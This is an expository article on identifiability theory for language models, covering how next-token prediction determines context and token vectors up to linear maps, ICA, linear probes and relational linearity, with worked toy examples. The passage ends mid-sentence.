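# Identifiability of latent concepts learned through next-token prediction

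## What a next-token predictor learns and what identifiability means

A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next in a passage. Developers initially train it only on this task. Researchers can often use a simple linear formula to read from the numbers inside a trained model whether a word is feminine, a sentence is French or a statement is true, even though nobody labeled these properties for the model. Identifiability theory, which comes from statistics, can help determine whether this happens by chance. Its theorems give conditions under which a model's predictions determine its internal numbers, or under which those numbers match hidden variables behind the text, up to a stated class of transformations.

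Two models can make identical predictions from quite different internal numbers, which is why Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, call it puzzling that the same linear patterns turn up in so many models. Someone who finds a pattern for gender in one model still needs a further argument to show that every model with the same predictions has the pattern, or that it is part of the process that produced the text.

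### How a model turns text into probabilities

The pieces of text are tokens, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define in *Speech and Language Processing* as words or parts of words. In English, most tokens are roughly words, but a twelve-word German paper title by Einstein comes to 27 tokens. In their running example, an illustrative model takes the context "So long and thanks for" and gives the next token a probability of 0.44 for *all*, 0.33 for *the*, 0.15 for *your* and 0.08 for *that*.

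To get there, a neural network first condenses the text so far, x, into a list of numbers, the context vector f(x). (Papers usually call it the embedding.) The model also stores a list of the same length for every token y in its vocabulary, the token vector g(y), which papers call the unembedding. For Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, the textbook chapter *Transformers* gives a vector length of 16,384 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products yields their dot product, f(x)·g(y), a score known as the logit. A function called the softmax then converts the logits into probabilities:

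p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum over all tokens y′ makes the results add up to one. All the complexity of a modern network is in f. Marconato and colleagues let f and g be any functions, limited only by the length of the vectors, so their results do not depend on a particular architecture.

The toy example below applies the formula to a vocabulary of four words. Each token vector has two numbers, the first for gender and the second for royalty. Suppose the network has computed the context vector (1, 0.5).

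| Token | Token vector | Logit | Probability | Loss if this token comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 0.644 | 0.44 |
| queen | (−1, 1) | −0.5 | 0.087 | 2.44 |
| man | (1, −1) | 0.5 | 0.237 | 1.44 |
| woman | (−1, −1) | −1.5 | 0.032 | 3.44 |

The softmax denominator cancels in the ratio of two tokens' probabilities, so the ratio depends only on the difference between their logits. The log-odds of *king* against *queen*, which is the logarithm of this ratio, is 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2. The log-odds of *man* against *woman* is also 2. In both pairs, this context makes the male word about 7.4 times as likely as the female word.

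The last column of the table gives the cross-entropy loss at each position. Jurafsky and Martin show that this loss equals minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. Training adjusts the numbers in the network to lower the average loss over the text.

Cross-entropy rewards a model for getting the conditional probabilities right. Suppose *king* follows a certain context 60% of the time and *queen* the other 40%. A model that predicts 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.673, while a model that predicts 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.984. The difference of 0.311 is the KL divergence of the second model's prediction from the true frequencies. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, weighted here by the true frequencies, and it is zero only when the two are equal. The loss depends on a model's vectors only through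 the probabilities they produce, so two models with equal probabilities have equal loss on every text, even if their vectors differ.

Most of the theory assumes that training has reached its ideal result, where the model's predictions equal the true probabilities. This requires enough data, a flexible enough network and successful optimisation. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) describes these assumptions as standard in identifiability work. This idealisation leaves out the later training on instructions and human preferences that chat assistants go through.

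### Concepts as hidden variables

A reader of the unfinished sentence "The ruler of the kingdom is a ..." expects *king* or *queen*, because the context fixes royalty and leaves gender open. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) uses almost the same sentence to introduce concept variables, which are unobserved variables that a theorist assumes helped to produce the text. In the paper's account, the context fixes some of these variables, the rest take values with probabilities that depend on the fixed ones, and the complete set of values determines the next token. Concept variables are part of a theorist's description of how text is produced, and another theorist might choose different ones for the same text.

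What a reader of the context can have is a posterior, p(c|x), the probability of each value c of the concept variables given the text seen. For the ruler sentence it might be close to 1 for royal and 0.6 for male. Liu and colleagues connect the posterior to the next token in one line:

p(y|x) = Σ_c p(y|c) p(c|x)

That is, the probability of token y is the sum, over all combinations of concept values, of each combination's posterior times the chance that it leads to y. In the four-word vocabulary each combination has exactly one word, so only one term of the sum is nonzero and the probability of *king* is the posterior of "male and royal". The context vector (0.2, 3) roughly matches the ruler sentence, giving *king* a probability of 0.597, *queen* 0.400 and the other two words less than 0.003 combined. Doubling its first number gives 0.4, the log-odds of male against female, and doubling the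 second gives 6, the log-odds of royal against common. Anyone who knows the token vectors can therefore calculate the posterior from the context vector.

The example works neatly because it gives each concept its own coordinate. A trained network has thousands of unlabeled coordinates, and in real text many different words can fit the same concepts. Jiang and colleagues assume that every token reveals the values of all its concepts, but Liu and colleagues drop this assumption. Theorems about concept variables differ in what they guarantee partly because of such choices.

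### What it means for something to be identifiable

The general definition is short. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, take a statistical model to be a family of probability distributions P_θ, one for each value of a parameter θ. The model is identifiable if equal distributions force equal parameters:

if P_θ₁ = P_θ₂, then θ₁ = θ₂

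Identifiability is defined by comparing whole distributions, so it does not depend on sample size. When it fails, neither unlimited data nor a better estimation method can fix the problem.

Hyvärinen and colleagues illustrate this with a coin. If the model's parameter is the chance of heads, θ, the model is identifiable because the long-run frequency of heads is θ. Suppose instead that a computer program draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads whenever the number is positive. The chance of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean and standard deviation of 1 give heads about 84 per cent of the time, as do a mean and standard deviation of 2, so no number of tosses can distinguish the two settings.

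The tosses do reveal the ratio of μ to σ, so the program is identifiable up to a common rescaling of the two. Marconato and colleagues use the same relaxed form of identifiability for language models, in which equal distributions imply that the parameters are equivalent in some stated sense. Here the parameters are the two functions f and g, and all pairs of functions that make exactly the same predictions form an equivalence class. If the vectors are varied enough, the members of that class differ only by an invertible linear map.

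How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what one wants to say about the result. Factor analysis, a much older technique, shows how serious it can be. It explains a set of measurements x by hidden factors s through a linear mixture, x = As + n, where A is a matrix of weights and n is noise. For example, the measurements might be school test scores and the factors verbal ability s₁ and numerical ability s₂, each normally distributed with variance one and uncorrelated with the other. The factors (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2 are also normal and uncorrelated with variance one, and they give the same distribution of test scores if A is adjusted to compensate. One analyst could therefore report verbal and numerical ability while another reports general ability and a leaning towards words over numbers, and both descriptions would fit the data equally well.

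Geometrically, the second analyst has rotated the first one's axes by 45 degrees and flipped one of them. Any other angle would fit the data equally well, because a cloud of uncorrelated standard normal variables is perfectly round and looks the same from every side. Counting also shows that the data can't determine A. With ten tests and ten factors, A has 100 entries, but the data supply only 55 distinct variances and covariances. *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models* (2025) still names rotation as the primary source of non-identification in factor analysis, in both linear and generalised models. The paper allows changes in the order and sign of the factors because these don't affect their interpretation, whereas a rotation changes what each factor means.

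Adding an assumption can remove the problem. If the factors are independent and *not* normally distributed, the cloud is no longer round. For example, two independent factors spread evenly between −1 and 1 fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees makes a diamond, in which an extreme value on one axis means the other must be near zero. The rotated factors are therefore dependent, so an analyst who assumes the true factors are independent can reject them. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this principle. Hyvärinen and colleagues prove that it recovers the original components up to their order, sign and scale.

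### Why the theorems need conditions

ICA in this form assumes that the observations are a linear mixture of the hidden variables, and few people would describe language that way. The natural generalisation is x = h(s), where h can be any smooth, invertible function of the independent hidden variables s. In this case, independence is not enough to identify s, whatever the shape of the distributions.

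Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the reason to a construction that Darmois published in 1952. It applies to any two related quantities, such as height and weight. It replaces each person's weight with its percentile among people of exactly the same height. These percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so they are independent of height, and height and percentile together still determine weight. Height and percentile are therefore one possible pair of independent "hidden components" for the data. The analyst could instead start with height plus weight, or a more complicated function of the two, and the same method would give another independent pair that also determines the data. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) proved in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted.

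Twenty years later the issue came back in deep learning as disentanglement. This is the attempt to learn a representation in which each coordinate follows one factor of variation, such as the position or colour of an object in a picture. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that for any two or more independent hidden variables z with a density, infinitely many invertible functions scramble them so that changing one original variable changes every new one, yet leave their joint distribution unchanged. Suppose a method finds coordinates that match z perfectly. The scrambled variables would have produced the same pictures with the same probabilities, and if those were the true variables, the method's coordinates would mix them together. Unlimited data would not settle which set is the true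 one, as *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image data sets. The random seed and the tuning settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and there seemed to be no way to pick out the good models without labels for the true factors. These results support the theorem, but the theorem is narrower than the word "impossible" suggests. It covers arbitrary data and factors that are independent of one another, though Locatello and colleagues expect something similar for dependent factors. They also say that real data may have structure that the right assumptions could exploit.

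Later work has looked for such assumptions. One, restated in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026), is that an additional observed variable, such as a time segment or a class label, shifts the distribution of the hidden variables in sufficiently many ways. The hidden variables are then identifiable up to their order and a separate transformation of each. Liu and colleagues' theorem requires enough variety among the token vectors, a condition they trace to this literature. In *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction*, Cai and Shi (2026) divide recent results on next-token prediction into those on what all models with the same predictions share and those on when a model recovers hidden structure that people can interpret. Both kinds of results hold only under certain conditions, so applying them to a particular trained model requires evidence that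 the model and its text meet those conditions.

To judge a claim that a model has recovered a concept, a reader first needs to know what the model is supposed to have recovered and which changes to the vectors would leave its predictions the same. The next questions are what the claim assumes about how concepts generate text, why a concept should appear as a direction, and what evidence there is for such a direction in a trained model. The claim also depends on whether the identifiability guarantee holds after finite, imperfect training and whether text alone can distinguish the concept from a rival concept. If both conditions are met, it is still open whether the model itself has the concept or an outside observer has merely decoded it, and whether the recovered structure amounts to meaning.

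## Stating what is supposed to be recovered

Someone who says that a language model has learned gender could mean that any other model trained equally well on the same text would have the same vectors, apart from a simple change of coordinates. They could also mean that the vectors match a concept variable that helped produce the text, or that the model has the meanings of words such as *king* and *queen*. Each claim needs its own evidence. Agreement between models is by far the easiest to measure, so people often use it to support the other two claims.

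### How agreement can be mistaken for discovery

Separately trained networks often have similar internal vectors. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which attributes this similarity to convergence on a single underlying reality. In *Position*, Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025) use identifiability theory to explain how such convergence can arise.

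Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems. For each model, they recorded how similar its vectors were for every pair of problems, then compared these records between models. The resulting score, centred kernel alignment, is 1 when two sets of vectors differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale. Trained models averaged 0.612, while untrained models with random weights averaged 0.864. The untrained models' similarity can only have come from what they shared without learning, such as their architecture and the problems themselves, so the trained models' score doesn't show that they learned some of the same structure behind the text.

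The reported convergence may also be partly an artifact of the measure. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that scores of this type stay above zero even for unrelated vectors, and that this baseline rises with the dimension of the vectors relative to the number of inputs. After they corrected for this and for the number of layers compared, most of the reported convergence between image and language models disappeared. Only agreement about which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours remained.

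Even genuine agreement would not settle what the vectors represent. Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that a state which responds to dogs may also respond to badly lit horses, and a correlation does not determine which it represents.

### Statistical and structural identifiability

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, give separate definitions for agreement between models and agreement with the truth. Let r(x) be the vector under study for an input x, which may be the context vector or a vector from an earlier layer. Take any two models that reach the lowest possible expected loss, and call their vectors r and r′. The vectors are *statistically* identifiable up to a group H of transformations, with tolerance ε, if some h in H satisfies

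‖r(x) − h(r′(x))‖ ≤ ε

for essentially every input. *Structural* identifiability replaces the second model with the truth. Let u(x) be the values of the hidden variables that make x most likely. Every best-fitting model must then have some h in H with

‖h(r(x)) − u(x)‖ ≤ ε.

With ε = 0, the match is exact.

Nelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with a straight line fitted to data that follow a curve. Suppose the true relationship is y = x², with x spread evenly between 0 and 1. With unlimited data, every analyst who fits a line by least squares gets y = x − 1/6. The line is statistically identifiable, but its slope is 1 everywhere, while the curve's slope rises from 0 to 2. The analysts' agreement is therefore not evidence that the true relationship is linear.

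The reverse inference is valid, because if two models are each within 0.1 of the truth after a rotation, some rotation brings them within 0.2 of each other.

The structural definition suits pictures better than unfinished sentences. A picture usually shows where an object is, but "The ruler of the kingdom is a ..." may be equally likely whether the ruler is male or female, in which case u(x) has no single value for gender. In theories of language, the quantity to be recovered is often the posterior instead.

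### Which differences count

How useful an identifiability result is depends on the group H. In the four-word example from the previous section, the token vectors for *king* (1, 1), *queen* (−1, 1), *man* (1, −1) and *woman* (−1, −1) form a square, with gender along the first axis and royalty along the second.

An invertible linear map can stretch and slant this square. Suppose a second model adds three times the second coordinate to the first. *King* moves to (4, 1), *queen* to (2, 1) and *man* to (−2, −1). Gender is still a linear function of the coordinates, the first minus three times the second. However, *king* was equally far from *queen* and *man* before, and is now about three times as far from *man* as from *queen*.

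Rigid transformations are combinations of rotations, reflections and shifts, so they preserve every distance, but they can mix the coordinates. A 45-degree rotation puts *king* at (0, 1.41) and *man* at (1.41, 0), and neither coordinate alone gives gender any more. A signed permutation can only reorder the coordinates and flip their signs, so a single coordinate still gives gender, although its position may change and positive values may now mean female.

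Linear identifiability is therefore enough to claim that a linear probe (a linear classifier trained to read a property from a model's vectors) will find gender in every best-fitting model. Claiming that certain words lie closest together requires rigid identifiability, and claiming that a particular coordinate is gender requires identifiability up to signed permutation. People who don't state their criterion can easily argue about different claims without realizing it. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes four studies that used different criteria and reached conflicting conclusions about the same models.

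### Vectors from earlier layers

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proved that context vectors are identifiable up to a linear map, under conditions set out in the next section. The theorem assumes that two models make the same predictions, which practical models rarely do, as *Challenges in Explaining Representational Similarity Through Identifiability* notes. It also covers only the last vector before the prediction, whereas many researchers look for concepts in middle layers.

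Nelson and colleagues extend the theory to those layers. Split each model into an early part, which computes r(x), and a later part d, which turns r(x) into the output. If two models always give the same output, then d(r(x)) = d′(r′(x)). If d′ is also invertible, its inverse can be applied to both sides:

r′(x) = d′⁻¹(d(r(x)))

The combined function d′⁻¹∘d thus converts one model's intermediate vectors into the other's. Now suppose the later layers stretch or squeeze the distance between nearby points by a factor of at most 1 + L. The combined function then changes distances by at most (1 + L)². If L is zero it changes none, and a classical theorem says that such a function must be a rigid transformation. (The proof also requires the later layers to be smooth and the vectors to fill a region without holes or dents.) For larger L, the vectors match up to a rigid transformation with an error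 of at most

ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ

where Δ is the largest distance between any two of the vectors and c depends on their length.

This bound is very loose. Nelson and colleagues give c as about 18.8 for vectors of three numbers. With that value, if the later layers change distances by just 1 per cent, the permitted error is 2.7 times Δ, larger than the whole cloud of vectors. The constant grows with vector length (the formula gives about 2.5 for a single number), and language models use vectors of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The theorem explains why gentler later layers should produce closer agreement, but it doesn't guarantee useful accuracy for a real language model.

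Language models raise two further difficulties. First, the argument needs equal outputs, but Nelson and colleagues apply it to context vectors that are fixed only up to a linear map, which can stretch distances by any amount. The log-odds are equal and could be used as the output instead, but then multiplying by the token vectors would also have to roughly preserve distances. Second, a transformer's later layers also use vectors from earlier positions in the text, so r(x) would have to include all of those vectors as well as the one at the last position.

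Some direct evidence suggests that intermediate layers differ mainly by a rotation. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) studied nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds vectors from a few entries in a learned dictionary, on one copy and applied it to another. The autoencoder did worse than always guessing the average vector. After a single rotation, fitted on one batch of data, it worked almost as well as on the original copy. The rotations looked like random draws from all possible rotations. This is what the theorem would lead one to expect, though the evidence so far comes only from very small models.

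### Removing the remaining ambiguity

Independent component analysis (ICA) can reduce a linear ambiguity to a signed permutation. The first step is whitening, which linearly transforms each model's vectors so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance one. If a linear map relates two models' vectors, another linear map U relates the whitened versions. Both whitened sets have the identity matrix I as their covariance, so U must satisfy UIUᵀ = I, which means it is a rotation or a reflection.

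Whitening turns the slanted figure from the *king* and *queen* example back into a square, possibly a tilted one. ICA then rotates the square until its coordinates are as far from normally distributed as possible. One measure of this is the average fourth power of a coordinate, which is 3 for a normal variable with variance one. If the four words are equally common, the average is 2 when the square stands on a corner and 1 when its sides line up with the axes. Since 1 is further from 3, ICA ends with the sides lined up. Two analysts who start from different models will therefore arrive at the same axes, up to order and sign.

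Nelson and colleagues prove that a small mismatch ε before ICA leads to a mismatch of at most Kε + K′ε² afterwards, where K and K′ depend on the data and the version of ICA. The components don't have to be truly independent, but ICA must settle on a clear best rotation, which can be hard in practice. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) ran ICA on a million vectors per layer from GPT-2 Small, and only 2 of the 12 layers converged by a strict standard. They could use ten layers after scaling all vectors to the same length and accepting fits in which about 95 per cent of the components had converged.

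### What the tests show for language models

Nelson and colleagues compared pairs of trained models. The models in each pair shared an architecture, a loss and a data set, except that in one pair they differed in size. The table gives the average error remaining after each type of alignment, as a fraction of the largest distance between any two vectors. Masked autoencoders learn to fill in hidden parts of their input, and ResNet-18 is an image classifier.

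| Model pair | Signed permutation | ICA | Rigid | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (language) | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Masked autoencoders, pair A | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Masked autoencoders, pair B | 0.218 | 0.175 | 0.104 | 0.048 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

Nelson and colleagues describe the linear alignment of the language models as excellent, which seems generous. Compared with a signed permutation, the best linear map removes about 40 per cent of the error for Pythia and about 80 per cent for the masked autoencoders. For Pythia, ICA achieves only a quarter of the improvement that the best rigid map does, so most of the rotation between the two models remains unresolved. The scale can also make a model look better than it is. A few unusually long vectors, which Liu and Han report are common in language models, increase the largest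 distance and so lower every score in the row.

The Pythia result comes from the penultimate-layer vectors of one pair of small models, on data from their training set. It therefore tests the linear theorem and ICA, but not the theorem about intermediate layers. The closest test of that theorem used small autoencoders trained on images of handwritten digits. Pairs of these autoencoders agreed more closely when their later layers distorted distances less, even though they did not reconstruct the digits perfectly.

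### What structural identifiability adds

Nelson and colleagues extend the result from agreement between two models to recovery of the true hidden variables by treating the real data-generating process as the second model. They assume that the hidden variables are independent and not normally distributed, and that a smooth, invertible function maps them to data while roughly preserving distances. If an autoencoder whose later layers have similar properties to this function reconstructs its input perfectly, ICA approximately recovers the hidden variables up to order and sign.

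They show that a white square moving across a black frame meets the distance condition, because each small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is. Text has no obvious equivalent, since *king* changes to *queen* with nothing in between. Next-token predictors also don't reconstruct their input, so this theorem does not apply to them.

Independence is just as doubtful for language. Suppose most of the royal characters in a body of text are men, so that gender and royalty are correlated. ICA always returns uncorrelated coordinates, so it cannot recover both gender and royalty. Every best-fitting model could still lead to the same coordinates, and an analyst who checked only whether the models agreed would not notice that the coordinates were wrong.

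The data can sometimes count against an assumption about how they arose. For example, if no rotation makes the components independent, at least one of the conditions must be false. But the data alone cannot confirm such an assumption, since a different set of hidden variables may produce the same observations, as in the scrambling result of Locatello and colleagues. Researchers can check recovery directly only where they know the true variables. On four image sets of this kind, ICA raised ordinary autoencoders' average score for how well each coordinate tracks a single factor from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the best specialised method. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard measures of recovery have built-in assumptions about the model and the data-generating process, so even these scores need to be interpreted with care.

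| Claim | What would establish it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two models have the same vectors | A proof that all best-fitting models agree up to a stated transformation, or a small error on new text after fitting that transformation, with untrained models as a baseline | Whether the vectors match anything in the process that produced the text |
| A model's vectors match the hidden variables behind the text | A theorem that links the vectors to those variables, plus evidence from outside the text for its assumptions about how the text arose | Whether the model uses the variables, and whether they amount to meanings |
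| A model has the meanings of words | An account of what gives a vector its meaning, and evidence that the model satisfies it | Whether that account of meaning is the right one |

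## Finding which transformations leave the predictions unchanged

If two next-token predictors give every token the same probability after every text, and the vectors of both models are varied enough, then an invertible linear map converts one model's context vectors into the other's. Roeder and colleagues proved this for a family of models that includes GPT-2 and GPT-3, and Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues proved a closely related theorem at about the same time in *ICE-BeeM* (2020). A claim about a concept therefore follows from a model's predictions only if it stays true under every such map.

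### A second model with the same predictions

It is easy to build an equivalent model on purpose. Start from the four-word model and add the second coordinate of every context vector to the first. This multiplies the context vectors by the matrix

A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]

whose rows are (1, 1) and (0, 1). The context vector (1, 0.5) becomes (1.5, 0.5). To keep the logits the same, subtract the first coordinate of every token vector from its second. This multiplies the token vectors by A⁻ᵀ, the inverse transpose of A, which is the inverse of A with its rows and columns swapped.

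| Token | First model's token vector | Second model's token vector | Logit in the second model | Logit in the first model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1.5 + 0 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| queen | (−1, 1) | (−1, 2) | −1.5 + 1 = −0.5 | −0.5 |
| man | (1, −1) | (1, −2) | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| woman | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) | −1.5 + 0 = −1.5 | −1.5 |

The logits also agree for every other context, because (Af)·(A⁻ᵀg) = f·g for any vectors f and g. The same is true of any other invertible matrix. For example, Hong (2026) notes in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* that whitening changes no token probability as long as the token vectors change to match.

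The geometry of the concepts does change. The difference between *king* and *queen* goes from (2, 0) to (2, −2), and so does the difference between *man* and *woman*, so the two remain parallel. The royalty difference, *king* minus *man*, stays at (0, 2). The angle between gender and royalty therefore goes from 90 degrees (a cosine of 0) in the first model to 135 degrees (a cosine of about −0.71) in the second. Both models make exactly the same predictions, so the right angle in the first is not evidence that gender and royalty are unrelated in the text.

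### Why the map has to be linear

Let f and g be the context and token vectors of one model and f′ and g′ those of another, all of length d. The softmax denominator cancels in the log-odds, so only differences between logits matter. Pick any token y₀ as a reference and write g₀(y) for the token difference g(y) − g(y₀). If the predictions are equal, the log-odds of every token y against y₀ are equal too:

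f(x)·g₀(y) = f′(x)·g₀′(y)

Once the token vectors are known, this is a linear equation for the context vector. In the example, with *woman* as the reference, the log-odds are 2 for *man* and 1 for *queen*. The second model's token differences are (2, −2) for *man* and (0, 2) for *queen*, so its context vector (a, b) must satisfy 2a − 2b = 2 and 2b = 1. The only solution is (1.5, 0.5).

Vectors of length d need d such equations. Choose d tokens whose differences from y₀ are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others, and make these differences the columns of a matrix G. Let G′ hold the other model's differences for the same tokens. Then

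Gᵀf(x) = G′ᵀf′(x)

and because G is invertible,

f(x) = (Gᵀ)⁻¹G′ᵀf′(x) = A f′(x)

The same d tokens are used for every context, so A is a single fixed matrix. A must also be invertible, because otherwise every context vector f(x) would lie in a subspace of fewer than d dimensions, and the theorem assumes that these vectors span all d dimensions.

The result for token vectors takes one more step. Replacing f′(x) with A⁻¹f(x) in the log-odds equation gives

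f(x)·g₀(y) = f(x)·A⁻ᵀg₀′(y)

for every context. Since the context vectors span the space, the two vectors multiplied by f(x) must be equal, so g₀(y) = A⁻ᵀg₀′(y).

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) states the theorem in both directions. Under the same condition, two models make the same predictions if and only if such a matrix A exists. The paper also notes that adding the same vector to every token vector changes no probability, which is why the theorem concerns differences between token vectors. The networks computing the vectors can have any number of layers, but the two models must share a vocabulary and their vectors must have the same number of dimensions. The predictions must also match exactly, because two models' predictions can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence while their vectors are far from linearly related.

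### How varied the vectors have to be

The proof needs the diversity condition, which requires d linearly independent token differences and d linearly independent context vectors. Getting d independent token differences takes a vocabulary of at least d + 1 tokens. Llama 3.1 405B has enough tokens, since its vocabulary is almost eight times its vector length.

Having enough tokens does not guarantee that their differences point in enough directions. Roeder and colleagues consider the condition mild, because randomly initialised token vectors have zero probability of falling exactly into a smaller subspace. But training could still leave the token differences very close to such a subspace. G would then still be invertible, but a tiny discrepancy in the log-odds can correspond to a large difference between context vectors.

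Roeder and colleagues assumed that the token differences of both models are varied enough. Marconato and colleagues show that the theorem holds if just one model satisfies the full diversity condition, so an analyst can check the model at hand and draw a conclusion about all other models with the same predictions and vector length.

Some models also add a bias to the logits, a fixed number for each token. The same theorem applies to these models if we append a constant 1 to the context vector and the bias to the token vector. The constant must be 1 in both models, so the original context vectors match up to an affine map, which is a linear map plus a fixed shift.

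Khemakhem and colleagues also derive an affine map, but in a different way. Their models give the probability of an observation, such as an image, for a known label. The normalising constant depends on the label, so it doesn't cancel when one label's equation is subtracted from another's, and this leaves a shift in the map. Their proof also uses derivatives with respect to the observation, which are defined for images but not for discrete text.

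Restricting the model can exclude most linear maps. One restriction is that the features must be non-negative and must take every combination of non-negative values. This excludes the matrix A from the example, because A sends the quarter-plane of non-negative vectors into the wedge where the first coordinate is at least as large as the second. The only maps left are those that reorder the coordinates and rescale each one separately. Another method is to add the square of every feature to the model. This excludes maps that mix features, because the square of a mixture of two features contains their product, which the separate squares can't reproduce. This method requires at least 2d + 1 sufficiently different labels. Ordinary language models have neither restriction, so their predictions alone do not give each concept its own coordinate.

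### The part of the vector that predictions ignore

Suppose the vocabulary contained only *king* and *man*. Their token vectors, (1, 1) and (1, −1), have the same first coordinate, so the first coordinate of the context vector changes both logits equally and doesn't affect the probabilities. A network could store gender, random noise or nothing in that coordinate without changing its predictions. Marconato and colleagues give a similar example with three tokens, in which a second model adds a wave to the coordinate that has no effect. The two models make the same predictions, but no linear map relates their context vectors.

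Context vectors can also fail to span the space. If they use only the first and second axes of a three-dimensional space, and the token differences use only the first and third, the dot product depends on the first axis alone. In the general case, Marconato and colleagues remove from the context vectors every direction in their span that is orthogonal to all token differences. They also remove from the token differences every direction in their span that is orthogonal to all context vectors. The remaining parts have the same dot products as the full vectors. The remaining context vectors and the remaining token differences each span k dimensions, and they call k the model's effective complexity.

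Let P and Q be the projections that keep the effective parts of the context vectors and token differences, and let P′ and Q′ do the same for another model. The two models are *extended-linearly equivalent* if they have the same k and there are matrices A and B of rank k such that

P f(x) = A P′ f′(x)

Q g₀(y) = B Q′ g₀′(y)

AᵀB = P′Q′

The last line ensures that the dot products agree. When every direction is effective, P′ and Q′ are the identity, so B is again the inverse transpose of A. Marconato and colleagues prove that two models make the same predictions if and only if they are equivalent in this sense. The result holds without a diversity condition, even when the two models' vectors have different numbers of dimensions. For example, a model with 1,000-dimensional vectors and one with 2,000-dimensional vectors can make identical predictions only if at least 1,000 dimensions of the larger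 model are ineffective.

Published models usually have vectors of different lengths. Roeder and colleagues tested their theorem on four sizes of GPT-2, which differ in depth and width, using about 2,000 sentences. For each pair of models, they reduced the vectors to between 16 and 768 principal components, the directions of greatest variance, then computed the mean canonical correlation. Vectors from the last layer matched much better than vectors from three earlier layers. This agrees with the theorem, but the test is loose because the four models have different vector lengths and don't make identical predictions. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a linear map can change which directions have the greatest variance, so after this reduction even two perfectly equivalent models could score below 1.

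A probe that reads gender from the full context vector may be using the ignored part, the directions that have no influence on the next token. Other models with the same predictions may have no trace of gender there. In an ordinary transformer, these directions of the final context vector affect nothing, but some newer systems feed the vector back into the network for several steps before producing a token. Hong constructs a case in which the ignored part drifts at random while the next-token predictions stay perfect. When the vector is fed back, the expected squared error grows in proportion to the number of steps.

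### Linear properties that all equivalent models share

Marconato and colleagues use the theorem to ask whether a linear pattern found in one model must be present in every model with the same predictions. They describe these patterns through questions appended to a text. Let s be a text such as "All roads lead to Rome", let q be a question about it, and let s+q be the text followed by the question. A model represents the question linearly if a single matrix K and a single vector k satisfy

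f(s+q) = K f(s) + k

for every text s. The paper requires this only for the directions that matter to the possible answers. It calls the property relational linearity.

A linear probe follows directly. Suppose q is "Is the text written in English?" and let δ be the token vector for *yes* minus the one for *no*. After the question, the log-odds of *yes* against *no* are

f(s+q)·δ = f(s)·Kᵀδ + k·δ

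The right-hand side is a linear function of f(s), so a linear probe with weights Kᵀδ can read the answer from the context vector before anyone asks the question. This is the answer the model would give, so if the model would classify a Dutch sentence as English, the probe will too. The theorem applies to a probe trained on correct labels only to the extent that the model's answers are correct.

Under the diversity condition, one substitution shows that every equivalent model has the property. If the primed model satisfies the equation with K and k, then

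f(s+q) = A f′(s+q) = AKA⁻¹ f(s) + Ak

so the other model satisfies it with AKA⁻¹ and Ak. Conversely, if any one model lacked the property, none of the others could have it. This is the result behind the title *All or None*. Without the diversity condition it still holds if the answer directions lie in the effective part of the token space and K uses only the effective part of the context vector.

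Therefore, if two models make the same predictions, any question that is linear in this sense in one is also linear in the other, even if they differ in architecture or random seed. The theorem does not establish that any particular question is linear in a trained model. Showing that requires experiments.

### When parallel differences survive

Parallel word differences, the best-known linear pattern, are less robust than relational linearity. Under the diversity condition, they are preserved because an invertible linear map keeps parallel vectors parallel. Without that condition, only the effective parts of the differences have to stay parallel. Suppose we add a third coordinate to all the vectors, set to 5 for *queen* and 0 for the other three tokens and every context. The probabilities stay the same, but *king* minus *queen* is now (2, 0, −5) and *man* minus *woman* is (2, 0, 0). These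 differences are no longer parallel, since their cosine similarity is about 0.37.

The predictions provide a way to test the effective parts without looking inside the model. Marconato and colleagues prove that the effective parts of two token differences are parallel if and only if the two log-odds stay in a fixed ratio across all contexts:

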